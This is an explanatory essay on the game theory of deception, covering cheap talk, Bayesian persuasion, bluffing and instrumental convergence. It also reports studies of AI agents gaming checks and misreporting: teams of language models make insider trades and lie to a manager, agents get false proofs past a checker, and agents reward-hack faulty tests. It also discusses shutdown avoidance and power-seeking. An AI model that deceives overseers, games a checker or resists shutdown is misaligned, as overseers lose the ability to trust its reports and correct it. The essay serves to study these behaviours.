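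Southan, Helena Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the general claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They argue that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to it, because the agent no longer has that goal after the change. One reply is that the agent decides while it still has the old goal, and can foresee that the change will defeat that goal. In an online discussion of the timing problem, one co-author allows that an agent might have a moral reason to keep its goal if it believes that the change would lead it to do something wrong. But that reason comes from a moral belief, which can't be assumed in the argument for goal preservation.

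### Whether most goals favour deception

The bidding argument starts from one particular goal, but a well-known claim about AI, called instrumental convergence, might extend it to nearly all goals. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals, the things they want for their own sake, would find many of the same means useful. These include staying in existence, preserving their goals, acquiring resources and improving their own thinking. Later writers added power to the list.

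If the instrumental convergence thesis is true, agents with unrelated goals can become rivals because they need the same resources. A system built to make paperclips and one built to cure a disease might compete for the same computers. Each could then gain if a false belief led the other to give some up. Convergence would therefore help to show that rivals matter and that their false beliefs can be useful, but not that an agent would gain more than it lost by causing those beliefs.

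Gallow makes a similar objection to convergence itself. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. A thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Similarly, a supplier facing a penalty of 15 would benefit if the buyer believed its claim, but should not make the claim.

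Gallow then asks what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. His model assigns each outcome a value independently, with no outcome favoured in advance. Outcomes include the agent's own choice, so the agent might like or dislike lying for its own sake. In any single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. An agent with random desires would therefore prefer the false bid to the truthful one only half the time.

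With three or more options, there is a small bias towards actions with more certain outcomes. Gallow measures an action's certainty by adding the squares of its outcomes' probabilities and taking the square root, so an action with only one possible outcome scores 1. The truthful bid, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, scores 0.82. The false bid has four possible outcomes, because it may win or lose and the buyer may or may not discover the lie. It scores 0.55 if these events are independent. A third option, declining to bid, has a certain outcome and scores 1. If the value of each outcome comes from the same normal distribution, declining is best about 37% of the time, the truthful bid 34% and the false bid 29%, so the bias works against lying in this case.

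Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose five prizes appear on successive days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is the agent's favourite only one time in five, so the agent will usually wait. But this is different from a bias towards survival. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, while a safe option ends the game, the same bias favours roulette. A supplier's lie might lead to more choices if it wins a contract, or fewer if it gets the supplier banned from future tenders.

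Tarsney replies that the convergence thesis is partly right. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, a randomly chosen goal is more likely to favour the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, almost any goal will favour it. Unlike Gallow's main model, Tarsney's allows different choices to lead to the same outcomes and excludes preferences about the choices themselves, so extra options cannot make an agent worse off.

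Which of two positions gives an agent more power often depends on what the agent wants. For example, a veto might let an agent rule out one of three possible outcomes, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. A boost might let it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the veto, which always prevents it, than with the boost, which prevents it 4/5 of the time. An agent that wants one particular outcome does better with the boost, which produces it 3/5 of the time instead of half the time.

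According to Tarsney, convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Power is also not always rivalrous. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when they want different things and refuse to give way.

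In Tarsney's model, an agent that can lie or tell the truth has at least as much power as one that can only tell the truth, provided others don't trust it less as a result. This gives most agents a reason to want the ability to deceive, but not a reason to use it in any particular case.

Thorstad criticises arguments that rely on counting possible goals. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards among the possible states of its environment favour states that leave more options open. Shutdown leaves an agent in a single state forever, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that we can infer little from this about the rewards a particular agent will have. He could commit many crimes against an old lady crossing the street but help her in only one way, so most rearrangements of his values would make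 him a criminal, yet it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, a supplier could make many more false statements about its workshop than true ones, but that does not make it likely to lie.

He also shows that the count depends on how one models the environment. If one replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to enter the network. A developer could then make the agent harmless by providing such a network.

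Thorstad's evidence that AI systems will have better values is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it would do with real tools and a goal, and models given the same goal can behave quite differently.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, argues that convergence comes from plans, not from agents' minds. He claims that if someone picked at random a plan that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The forum post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* disputes this. The bidding case shows how an effect like the one Bensinger describes could produce lies. False bids win three times as often as truthful ones, so if a system generates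 equal numbers of each and keeps only the winners, three quarters of the bids it keeps will be false, even if it has no inclination to lie. The mix would be different if the system also counted penalties or never generated false bids.

How much power an agent wants also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, since it may place some value on people elsewhere. Similarly, a supplier that places some value on the buyer's welfare might exaggerate a little but not tell a lie that would ruin the buyer.

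Wanting to survive does not by itself lead to deception either. In Ward and colleagues' shutdown game, an AI that shares the human's aims gains as much from staying switched on as one that doesn't, but it can help openly, so only an AI with other aims has something to hide. Thorstad, despite his doubts about convergence, accepts that a system seeking to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. But an AI with other aims would do better to act openly and let the human shut it down if staying on were worth only 0.5 instead of 10 and shutdown meant losing only 0.5. It would then get 0.5 by acting openly and −0.5 by pretending to share the human's aims.

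## How much rivals can believe of each other's talk

A lie works only if the listener has some reason to believe it. The valve buyer stopped trusting bids once suppliers who couldn't do the job made the same claim as often as those who could. A liar therefore depends on others using the same words truthfully.

The bids were cheap talk, and game theorists call the outcome in which the buyer ignores them a "babbling" equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every cheap-talk game has one. Some games also have equilibria in which messages carry information. Pure opponents gain nothing from these, agents with identical interests can tell each other everything, and most rivals fall somewhere in between.

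### The spare-parts order

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align. The sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

Suppose the valve buyer asks its supplier, who has inspected the plant, how many spare valves to order for the year. The true need could be anything from 0 to 1,000, with every number equally likely. The buyer wants to order exactly what it needs. The supplier wants the buyer to order 50 more than that, but no more, because it has to take back valves from badly overstocked customers.

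The need θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the buyer orders a, and the supplier's bias b is 0.05, all in thousands of valves. The buyer's loss is (a − θ)² and the supplier's is (a − θ − b)², so doubling an error quadruples the loss.

The buyer cannot trust an exact figure, because the supplier wants the order to be 50 more than the buyer needs. If the buyer ordered whatever number the supplier named, a supplier that saw a need of 600 would name 650. If the buyer learned to subtract 50, the supplier would name 700. The supplier would offset any other correction in the same way.

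The buyer can trust a vaguer report. Suppose the supplier can report only that the need is low, medium or high, and the buyer orders the average need for that category. To get a larger order, the supplier would have to report a higher category, which usually adds far more valves than the supplier wants.

The boundaries between categories have to be in the right places for this to work. Consider a need t that lies exactly on a boundary, with a category of length L below it and one of length U above. The buyer orders the midpoint of whichever category it hears, so the lower report leads to an order of t − L/2 and the higher one to t + U/2. At the boundary, the supplier must be indifferent between the two reports, or it would misreport needs just to one side of it. With squared losses, it is indifferent when its ideal order, t + b, is halfway between the two orders:

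t + b = ½[(t − L/2) + (t + U/2)] = t + (U − L)/4

Hence U = L + 4b, and each category is 4b longer than the one below it.

With b = 0.05, each category is 0.2 longer than the last. Three categories of length L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 must add up to 1, so L is about 0.133 and the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467. In valves, this gives:

| Report | True need | Buyer orders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 133 | 67 |
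| Medium | 133 to 467 | 300 |
| High | 467 to 1,000 | 733 |

A supplier that sees a need of 133 would like an order of 183, which is about 117 away from both 67 and 300. A fourth category would not fit, because even if the shortest had no length, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the total length of 1.

The lowest category is the shortest because the supplier is biased upwards. The supplier has little reason to understate the need, so the buyer can take a low report more literally than a high one.

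A larger bias allows fewer categories. Two categories require 2L + 4b = 1, so L is positive only if b is below 0.25. The buyer therefore should not believe anything it hears from a supplier that wants to sell 250 or more extra valves, even though both would lose from a wildly wrong order.

Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected some incorrect statements in the proof without changing the theorem. The limit of 0.25 applies to a single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that many rounds of conversation improve the achievable payoffs for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, so a long conversation can be useful at some biases where a single message conveys nothing useful.

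### Who loses when the sender is not trusted

A buyer that knows the supplier's motives is not misled on average. After a high report, it orders 733 valves, which is the average need when the supplier makes that report. If the plant needs only 500 valves, the buyer orders 233 too many, whereas it would have ordered 500 without any advice. But it orders too few as often as too many, and on average the supplier does not get its extra 50 valves.

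The average losses in each equilibrium, with b = 0.05, are:

| Categories | Cut-offs | Buyer's loss | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (babbling) | None | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Two | 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Three | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The supplier's loss is always b², or 0.0025, more than the buyer's. Both therefore prefer the equilibrium with the most categories, as Wolitzky shows for any game with these losses. If the supplier could bind itself to report the exact need, its loss would fall to 0.0025. Being free to exaggerate makes the supplier worse off because the buyer takes this into account. Tarsney argues that an agent loses nothing by being able to lie unless others trust it less as a result, as the buyer does here.

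Talk can be more informative when there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. Each product's value to the buyer is a random number between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller truthfully names the better product, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller cares only about making a sale and earns the same from either product, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. But this honesty may be fragile, because a slightly higher commission on one product would tempt the seller to recommend it every time.

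A second adviser can also help. Suppose that whenever the two advisers' reports differ, the receiver takes the action both advisers dislike most. Neither can then gain by lying if the other is honest, so both may as well tell the truth. Wolitzky says that it isn't necessarily realistic to assume such an action exists, though a similar method works when the range of possible states is large compared with the advisers' biases.

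### What makes lies work again

These results rest on the common assumption that the receiver understands the sender's strategy. Little's (2023) overview of formal work on persuasion, for example, covers only models in which the target is fully rational. Crawford dropped this assumption in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), where some senders are honest and some receivers are credulous.

Crawford's example is the D-Day landings of 1944, when the Allies pretended they would attack Calais but attacked Normandy. His slides for *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give the payoffs below, with the Allies' first. Calais is closer to England, so an undefended Calais is worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy.

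| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

If everyone calculates perfectly and knows that everyone else does, announcing a target achieves nothing. Whatever the Allies announce, they attack Calais two times in five, the Germans defend it three times in five, and the Allies' average payoff is 0.2.

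A simplified version of Crawford's model shows how this changes. Suppose half of all Allied commanders are honest, so they announce Calais and attack it, and half of all German commanders believe whatever they hear. The remaining commanders on both sides calculate the odds.

A calculating Allied commander can now announce Calais and attack Normandy. Credulous Germans defend Calais because they believe the announcement, and calculating Germans defend it even though they know that half of these announcements are lies. Defending Calais gives the calculating Germans an average payoff of 0, while defending Normandy would give them −0.5, because they lose so much if the Allies attack Calais when it is undefended. The lie therefore wins the Allies 1 every time against both kinds of Germans, five times what the Allies could expect without it.

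The opposite lie, announcing Normandy and attacking Calais, would win 2 against a credulous German. But calculating Germans know that no honest commander announces Normandy, so they would defend Calais. The lie would therefore average only 0.5. Announcing Normandy becomes the better lie if more than two thirds of the Germans are credulous. An Allied commander must consider both how many Germans are credulous and which beach is the better prize.

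If fewer than 40% of the announcements of Calais came from honest commanders, the calculating Germans would move to Normandy. The usual lie would then score 0 on average, and the calculating commanders would have to go back to randomising. Crawford found that when enough players calculate, their randomising protects credulous players from exploitation too.

Honest senders thus give even a careful listener a reason to act on a message, and credulous listeners can make a lie worth telling when careful ones would ignore it. Honest senders and credulous listeners can also improve communication. In work Wolitzky describes, Chen, Kartik and Sobel take games like the spare-parts order and add a tiny chance that the sender is honest and a tiny chance that the receiver is credulous. These additions rule out babbling whenever a more informative equilibrium exists, provided that higher needs never lead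 to lower reports and higher reports never lead to lower orders.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A sender may be able to influence a rational receiver without making any false statement. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers the two kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (In an exact tie, the model assumes that she does what the prosecutor prefers.)

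The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he uses a perfect test, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

The prosecutor does better with a test that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

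The prosecutor cannot gain by having the test implicate more innocent defendants, because even one more would lower the chance of guilt below 50% and the judge would acquit everyone implicated. He also has no reason to let the test clear any guilty defendant, since implicating them makes the result more convincing. The 40 defendants whom the test clears are therefore certainly innocent.

The judge's beliefs are correct on average, because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the true share of guilty defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule places no other limit on the sender. A sender who can design a suitable investigation can produce any set of beliefs with the right average.

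The prosecutor can influence the judge because he cannot lie. If he could report whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who must report the results truthfully gains at least as much from communicating as a sender in any other communication game, including games that allow lying. A prosecutor who could lie would therefore get no more than 60 convictions from a judge who understood what he was doing.

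The assumption that the sender must report the result is strong but sometimes realistic. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Medical researchers who want a major journal to consider a trial must register it before enrolling anyone. A software firm that offers a limited free trial chooses what customers can learn from it, but customers see the result for themselves.

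*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when the sender can sometimes interfere with the report. In one example, a central bank usually publishes its official report but sometimes releases whatever the country's leader wants, and a firm deciding how much to invest cannot tell which it is reading. Suppose our prosecutor can replace 20% of test results with a finding of guilt. He can make up for this by choosing an official test that implicates only two innocent defendants in seven, and the judge still convicts 60 in 100. But if he can replace more than three results in seven, then even with a perfect official test, more than 30 innocent defendants in 100 would receive a finding of guilt, so the judge would acquit everyone.

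The prosecutor also needs to know how many defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know this but faces a judge who does. If only 25% were guilty and the prosecutor used the test designed for 30%, a defendant implicated by the test would have about a 44% chance of being guilty. The judge would acquit every defendant, so the prosecutor would have done better with a perfect test.

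### Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow write of the sender's "intent of manipulating" the receiver's action. The prosecutor in their example has the incentive and the intent, two of Carroll and colleagues' four marks of manipulation. But he hides nothing, because the judge knows both the test and its purpose, so he is not manipulating the judge if manipulation has to be covert.

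It is harder to say whether the prosecutor harms the judge. With the test, she decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also be right in 70 cases if she acquitted everyone without an investigation. She is no worse off, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, and 30 innocent people are convicted who would otherwise have gone free.

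The judge can be misled in particular cases even though she is right on average. When the test implicates an innocent defendant, the probability she assigns to guilt rises from 30% to 50%, which moves her further from the truth. On Fallis and Lewis's analysis, the result misleads her, and because the prosecutor gains from it, it counts as functional deception. The 40 cases in which she becomes certain of a true fact offset these errors, but she still convicts innocent people.

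The arrangement would clearly be manipulative if the judge did not know how the prosecutor chose the test. If she thought the test was perfect, she would be certain that all 60 defendants were guilty, and her beliefs would no longer be correct on average. Similarly, a supplier that quietly chooses an easy test for its valves can report the results truthfully and still manipulate a buyer who assumes the test was hard.

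### How people behave in experiments

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in the laboratory. Senders' messages contained more information about the true state than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. Average earnings were still very close to what the theory predicts.

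*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. A sender who knew the true state advised a receiver whose task was to match it, but the sender had an incentive to exaggerate. The same people played a version with three possible states and another with five. Hsieh and Wang sorted them by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason.

In the spare-parts example, a supplier that does not think ahead reports a need of 600 as 600. One that expects the buyer to believe it says 650, and one that expects the buyer to subtract 50 says 700. In equilibrium this reasoning never settles on an exact number, but real people stop after a step or two, so their reports carry more information than vague categories would. Even a supplier that always adds 50 reveals its exact need to a buyer that knows to subtract 50.

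The trust seen in shorter experiments may not last. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders reported to one receiver at the same time. Each sender's preferences were private, so the receiver did not know how much to discount each report. The senders exaggerated consistently, but at first their messages revealed more than the theory predicts. Over time they exaggerated more, and communication broke down. Adding a second sender therefore does not guarantee honesty, although an equilibrium with two senders can be fully honest under suitable assumptions. The result also suggests that some of the trust in shorter experiments comes from inexperience.

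Another possible explanation is that people dislike lying. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modifies Crawford and Sobel's model so that sending a message far from the truth lowers the sender's payoff. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, varied how much a lie would gain the sender and cost the receiver. A purely selfish sender would consider only its own gain. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) reanalyse Gneezy's results in *Deception* and report that his participants lied mainly when they stood to gain a lot or when the lie did the receiver little harm.

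A fixed loss for each lie, like the 3 that the honest supplier assigned to a false bid, cannot explain this. If a lie gains the sender $1, a fixed loss would deter the same people whether the lie cost the receiver $1 or $10. A simple concern for how the money is shared does not fit the results either. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that people feel guilty about leaving someone with less than that person expected. A lie that costs the receiver more would then cause more guilt, but a large enough gain could still outweigh that guilt.

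An agent that cares only about its own goal would not feel this guilt. People used to dealing with other people may therefore trust it more than they should, at least until they learn how it behaves.

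## When agents share the same goal

Both suppliers in the valve example could describe their goal as "win the contract", but they are rivals because each wants a different firm to win. Two machinists in the winning workshop who want the valves finished by Friday also share a goal, but they are not rivals, because one outcome satisfies them both.

The two cases differ in how the agents rank complete outcomes. The machinists rank them in the same order, so they are in a common-interest game. The suppliers disagree about whether it is better for the first firm or the second to win. Even identical programs can be rivals. If a bidding program maximises the profit of whichever firm runs it, two copies are rivals when competing firms run them and teammates when one firm runs both.

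### Why teammates gain nothing by lying

Suppose A has some evidence, B chooses an action, and both receive the same payoff. Both reason soundly and assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence (their prior beliefs).

If A reports all its evidence, B will choose the action with the highest expected payoff. A would have chosen the same action, because it starts from the same probabilities, updates them in the same way and wants the same thing. A therefore can't expect to gain by lying, since a lie either leaves B's action unchanged or leads B to one that A expects to be no better.

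Ward and colleagues prove that if a sender affects a target's payoff only by influencing what the target does, the target gets its highest possible payoff when the sender is truthful. When the sender and target have identical payoffs, being truthful also gives the sender its highest possible payoff.

Teammates can still end up in a babbling equilibrium, in which B ignores whatever A says, but neither would gain by misleading the other.

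### When teammates start from different beliefs

Suppose A and B are driving a shipment of medicine to a hospital. If the east route is safe, taking it is worth 10 to both of them. If it isn't, they lose the load and get 0. The west route is slower but certain, and is worth 6 to both. East is the better choice if its chance of being safe is above 0.6.

A puts that chance at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.4. B makes the decision, and it trusts A's reported observations but not A's opinions. If they had started from the same prior, A's confidence would be evidence that A had seen something. B instead thinks A is an optimist, so it ignores the 0.9 and chooses west.

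A could claim to have seen a lorry come through from the east that morning. Both agree that a lorry would appear with probability 0.8 if the route were safe and 0.2 if it weren't. After hearing the claim, B's probability that the route is safe rises to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73

and B goes east. By A's own lights, the invented lorry has raised their expected payoff from 6 to 9. By B's original beliefs, it has lowered it from 6 to 4. A has deceived B about the lorry but not about the route, which A sincerely believes is safe.

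A could also go and watch the road. The table compares the options, using each driver's original beliefs and assuming that watching costs nothing.

| What A does | Payoff A expects | Payoff by B's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only its opinion | 6 | 6 |
| Invents a lorry, and B believes it | 9 | 4 |
| Invents a lorry, and B does not believe it | 6 | 6 |
| Watches the road and reports honestly | 8.76 | 6.56 |

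Both drivers believe that it is better for A to look and report honestly than to rely on opinion alone. A also gains nearly as much from doing this as from a successful lie, so lying is A's best choice only if the chance that B disbelieves the lie is below 8%. A has a much stronger reason to lie if it has no time to look.

Suppose A reports every real lorry but sometimes invents one. B should still go east after a report if A does this on no more than about 22% of the mornings when no lorry appears. Above that rate, B should ignore all of A's reports, including the true ones, as the valve buyer came to ignore bids.

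A's lie serves the common goal if the east route is safe on more than 60% of comparable days, but harms both agents if it is safe on fewer, even though A meant to help. A shared goal removes A's selfish reasons to lie, but A's overconfidence can still harm B.

### Errors, credit and survival

A teammate's predictable errors can also make a lie useful. Suppose A and B have the same priors, and A's evidence puts the chance that the east route is safe at 0.7, so going east has an expected payoff of 7. But B is overcautious and will go east only if A reports at least 0.8. By reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7, A raises their shared expected payoff from 6 to 7.

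If B is willing to listen, A could explain that 0.6 is enough, and would then have no need to lie. A might also be wrong to think B has made an error. If an unsafe road would lose them the vehicle as well as the load, so that this outcome was worth −10 instead of 0, B's threshold of 0.8 would be right. East would be worth only 4 at a probability of 0.7, and A's exaggeration would leave them 2 worse off.

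Giving agents individual credit changes their goals. Suppose A receives a personal bonus worth 2 whenever B takes the eastern route at A's suggestion. A now gains from that choice if the chance that the route is safe is above 0.4, while the team gains only if it is above 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, A has a reason to exaggerate the route's safety at the team's expense. Its interests partly conflict with B's, like those of the supplier who wanted to sell 50 extra valves.

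Wanting to stay on the team can have the same effect. If the team would replace a member for making a mistake, that member has a reason to hide it, even if hiding it harms the team more than the mistake did.

### When a team misleads an outsider

Teammates who are honest with each other may still deceive outsiders. If a supplier's engineer and sales manager both want the firm to win a contract, they should tell each other the truth about the workshop's capacity, but they may both want the buyer to believe something different.

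A team can sometimes gain by deceiving one of its own members. If the sales manager is a poor liar, the engineer might falsely tell him that the workshop can meet the deadline, so that he sounds sincere to the buyer. The proof that teammates gain nothing by lying assumed that B's beliefs affected the outcome only through the action B chose. Here the manager's belief also affects the outcome by making him sound sincere.

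A team of agents might deceive outsiders more readily than a single agent because no member feels responsible, or less readily because any member can object. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, compared single language models with teams of three in a simulated investment firm. The public advice was to hold a company's stock, but an insider had revealed that the company was about to merge. The model could commit insider trading by acting on the tip, and then had to explain its decision to a manager. If the explanation was deceptive, the manager asked directly whether the model had known about the merger.

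In the teams, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third decided whether to trade and reported to the manager. Onyame and colleagues used seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. They combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure. Each model had 100 runs per combination, which gave 14,000 runs for single agents and 14,000 for teams.

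| Result | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Made the insider trade | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a deceptive report, among runs with a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Maintained the deception when asked, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams persistently deceived at twice the rate of single agents, almost entirely because they made more insider trades. Once they had traded, single agents and teams lied at nearly the same rate. If teams had traded as rarely as single agents did, their rate of persistent deception would have been about 32%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these teams misbehaved more often, and weaker evidence that they were more inclined to lie about it. In some transcripts, though, team members agreed on a cover story before answering the manager.

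The gap varied greatly between models. Persistent deception rose from 23.5% to 75.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 44.2% to 46.9% for Gemma-3-12B. The gap was largest when the firm faced closure and the agent might be replaced or deleted. Under that pressure, the rate was 9% for single agents and 80% for teams, even with instructions to act lawfully and avoid deception. Because the threat applied to the whole enterprise, this is evidence about teams under pressure rather than members competing with each other to survive.

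It is unclear how much of the gap came from the agents' interaction. The first agent's role included passing on relevant private signals, so dividing up the job may have made the insider tip look like ordinary business information. A fairer comparison would have a single agent perform the same three roles in turn. Onyame and colleagues also tested a team in which all three agents joined a shared discussion, but only with Llama-3.1-8B and two kinds of pressure. When the firm faced closure, the rate of persistent deception was 24% for the single agent, 85% for the original team and 78% for the discussion group.

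All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the study used only one basic scenario. Another language model judged the results, although a person who checked 700 runs agreed with it every time. Training on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, reduced the teams' rate from 62% to 30%. A further stage, in which a smaller model trained for honesty guided each model's own answers, reduced it to 15%.

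### Cheats and whistleblowers

In a 2026 experiment, Google DeepMind gave agents a common task but let them compete for parts of it, according to Clark's (2026) summary of the paper in *Import AI 472*. The researchers set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical problems ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the organisers would detect cheating and give it no credit.

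The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library of every proof the automatic checker had accepted. They had correctly solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one agent found a way to get the checker to accept a false solution. The checker did not fully test whether a proof established the intended statement, according to *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026). The false solution went into the library automatically, where other agents could copy the method. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

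The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine used the trick despite their instructions, five hesitated before joining in, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 14 cheated.

The set-up helps explain why some agents changed their minds. An accepted proof removed its problem from the pool, so an honest agent could work on a proof for a long time and then lose the problem to a cheat. Some agents had also seen false proofs accepted and concluded that the warning about detection was a bluff. All 100 agents may have wanted the problems solved, but they were also rivals, because each could gain credit at the others' expense.

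The agents that cheated gained credit by misleading the checker and anyone who relied on its results, which makes this functional deception. They did not need to deceive their teammates, who could read the method in the library.

The objectors warned other agents, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the checker. One announced a boycott in its research journal and stopped proving theorems. Their protests did not stop the cheating, because nobody monitored the complaints channel and the agents could not dispute a result, remove a false proof or penalise another agent. The experiment was a single run of one model, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. At least one objector suspected that the exercise was a test of its behaviour, and it might have behaved better than usual as a result.

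The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the researchers recommend giving agents channels that they will want to use and that people can monitor, since agents may otherwise create hidden ones. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents linked to OpenAI coordinated through improvised message boards while breaking into an outside platform. DeepMind's open library made the cheating easy to trace, but it also spread the method to agents that might never have found it themselves.

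*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads. The agents wrote programs to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to get past the faulty test. In teams, each agent could see what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

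In one of the main experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents could still submit their own solutions after a teammate had succeeded, so losing problems to faster cheaters cannot explain the spread. Acceptance may have made cheating seem permissible, or agents may have learned how to cheat from the record. Both probably contributed, because agents also copied rejected cheats, though less often. Models also differed in how they responded, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

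Vaid's results also show that comparisons between teams and single agents can easily mislead. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. A similar difference in instructions could explain some of the gap that Onyame and colleagues found.

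Testing agents separately can miss what they will do together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. In Vaid's experiments, the same model could follow the rule when it could see an honest record and break it after one teammate's success.

Warnings worked better in these experiments than in DeepMind's, provided the system had not already accepted a cheat. With one cheat in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label. DeepMind's whistleblowers faced this harder case, because they objected after the checker had accepted the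 false proofs.

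## Bluffing, hidden roles and broken alliances

Teammates can believe each other because they want the same outcome. Two players in a zero-sum game want opposite outcomes, so if both understand the game, talking doesn't change either player's average payoff. If the speaker's average payoff without talk is v, the speaker can still get at least v with talk by sending messages at random and otherwise playing as before. The listener can keep the speaker from getting more than v by ignoring the messages, so the speaker gets exactly v. A message that helped the speaker would hurt a listener who acted on it, so the listener would stop acting on it.

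Crawford's D-Day game is zero-sum, which is why announcing a target gained the Allies nothing until the model included honest commanders and credulous ones.

An action is harder to ignore than a statement because it changes what is at stake. A poker player's opponent can ignore the claim "I have a king", but if the player bets $10, the opponent must either call by paying $10 to see the cards or give up the pot. Players with strong hands like to bet because they profit when the opponent calls, so a player with a weak hand can bluff by betting as they would.

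### How often to bluff

Suppose that in the last round of a poker hand, with P dollars in the pot, one player may bet B dollars. The bettor's hand is either unbeatable or worthless, and the opponent's hand beats only the worthless ones. The opponent would fold to every bet if the bettor never bluffed, but might do better to call every time if the bettor always bet.

Let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins P + B from a bluff and loses B to a strong hand, while folding brings 0. The opponent is indifferent when

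x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, so x = B/(P + 2B)

A bettor with a worthless hand gets 0 by not betting. A bluff wins P if the opponent folds and loses B if the opponent calls. If c is the chance of a call, the bettor is indifferent when

(1 − c)P = cB, so c = P/(P + B)

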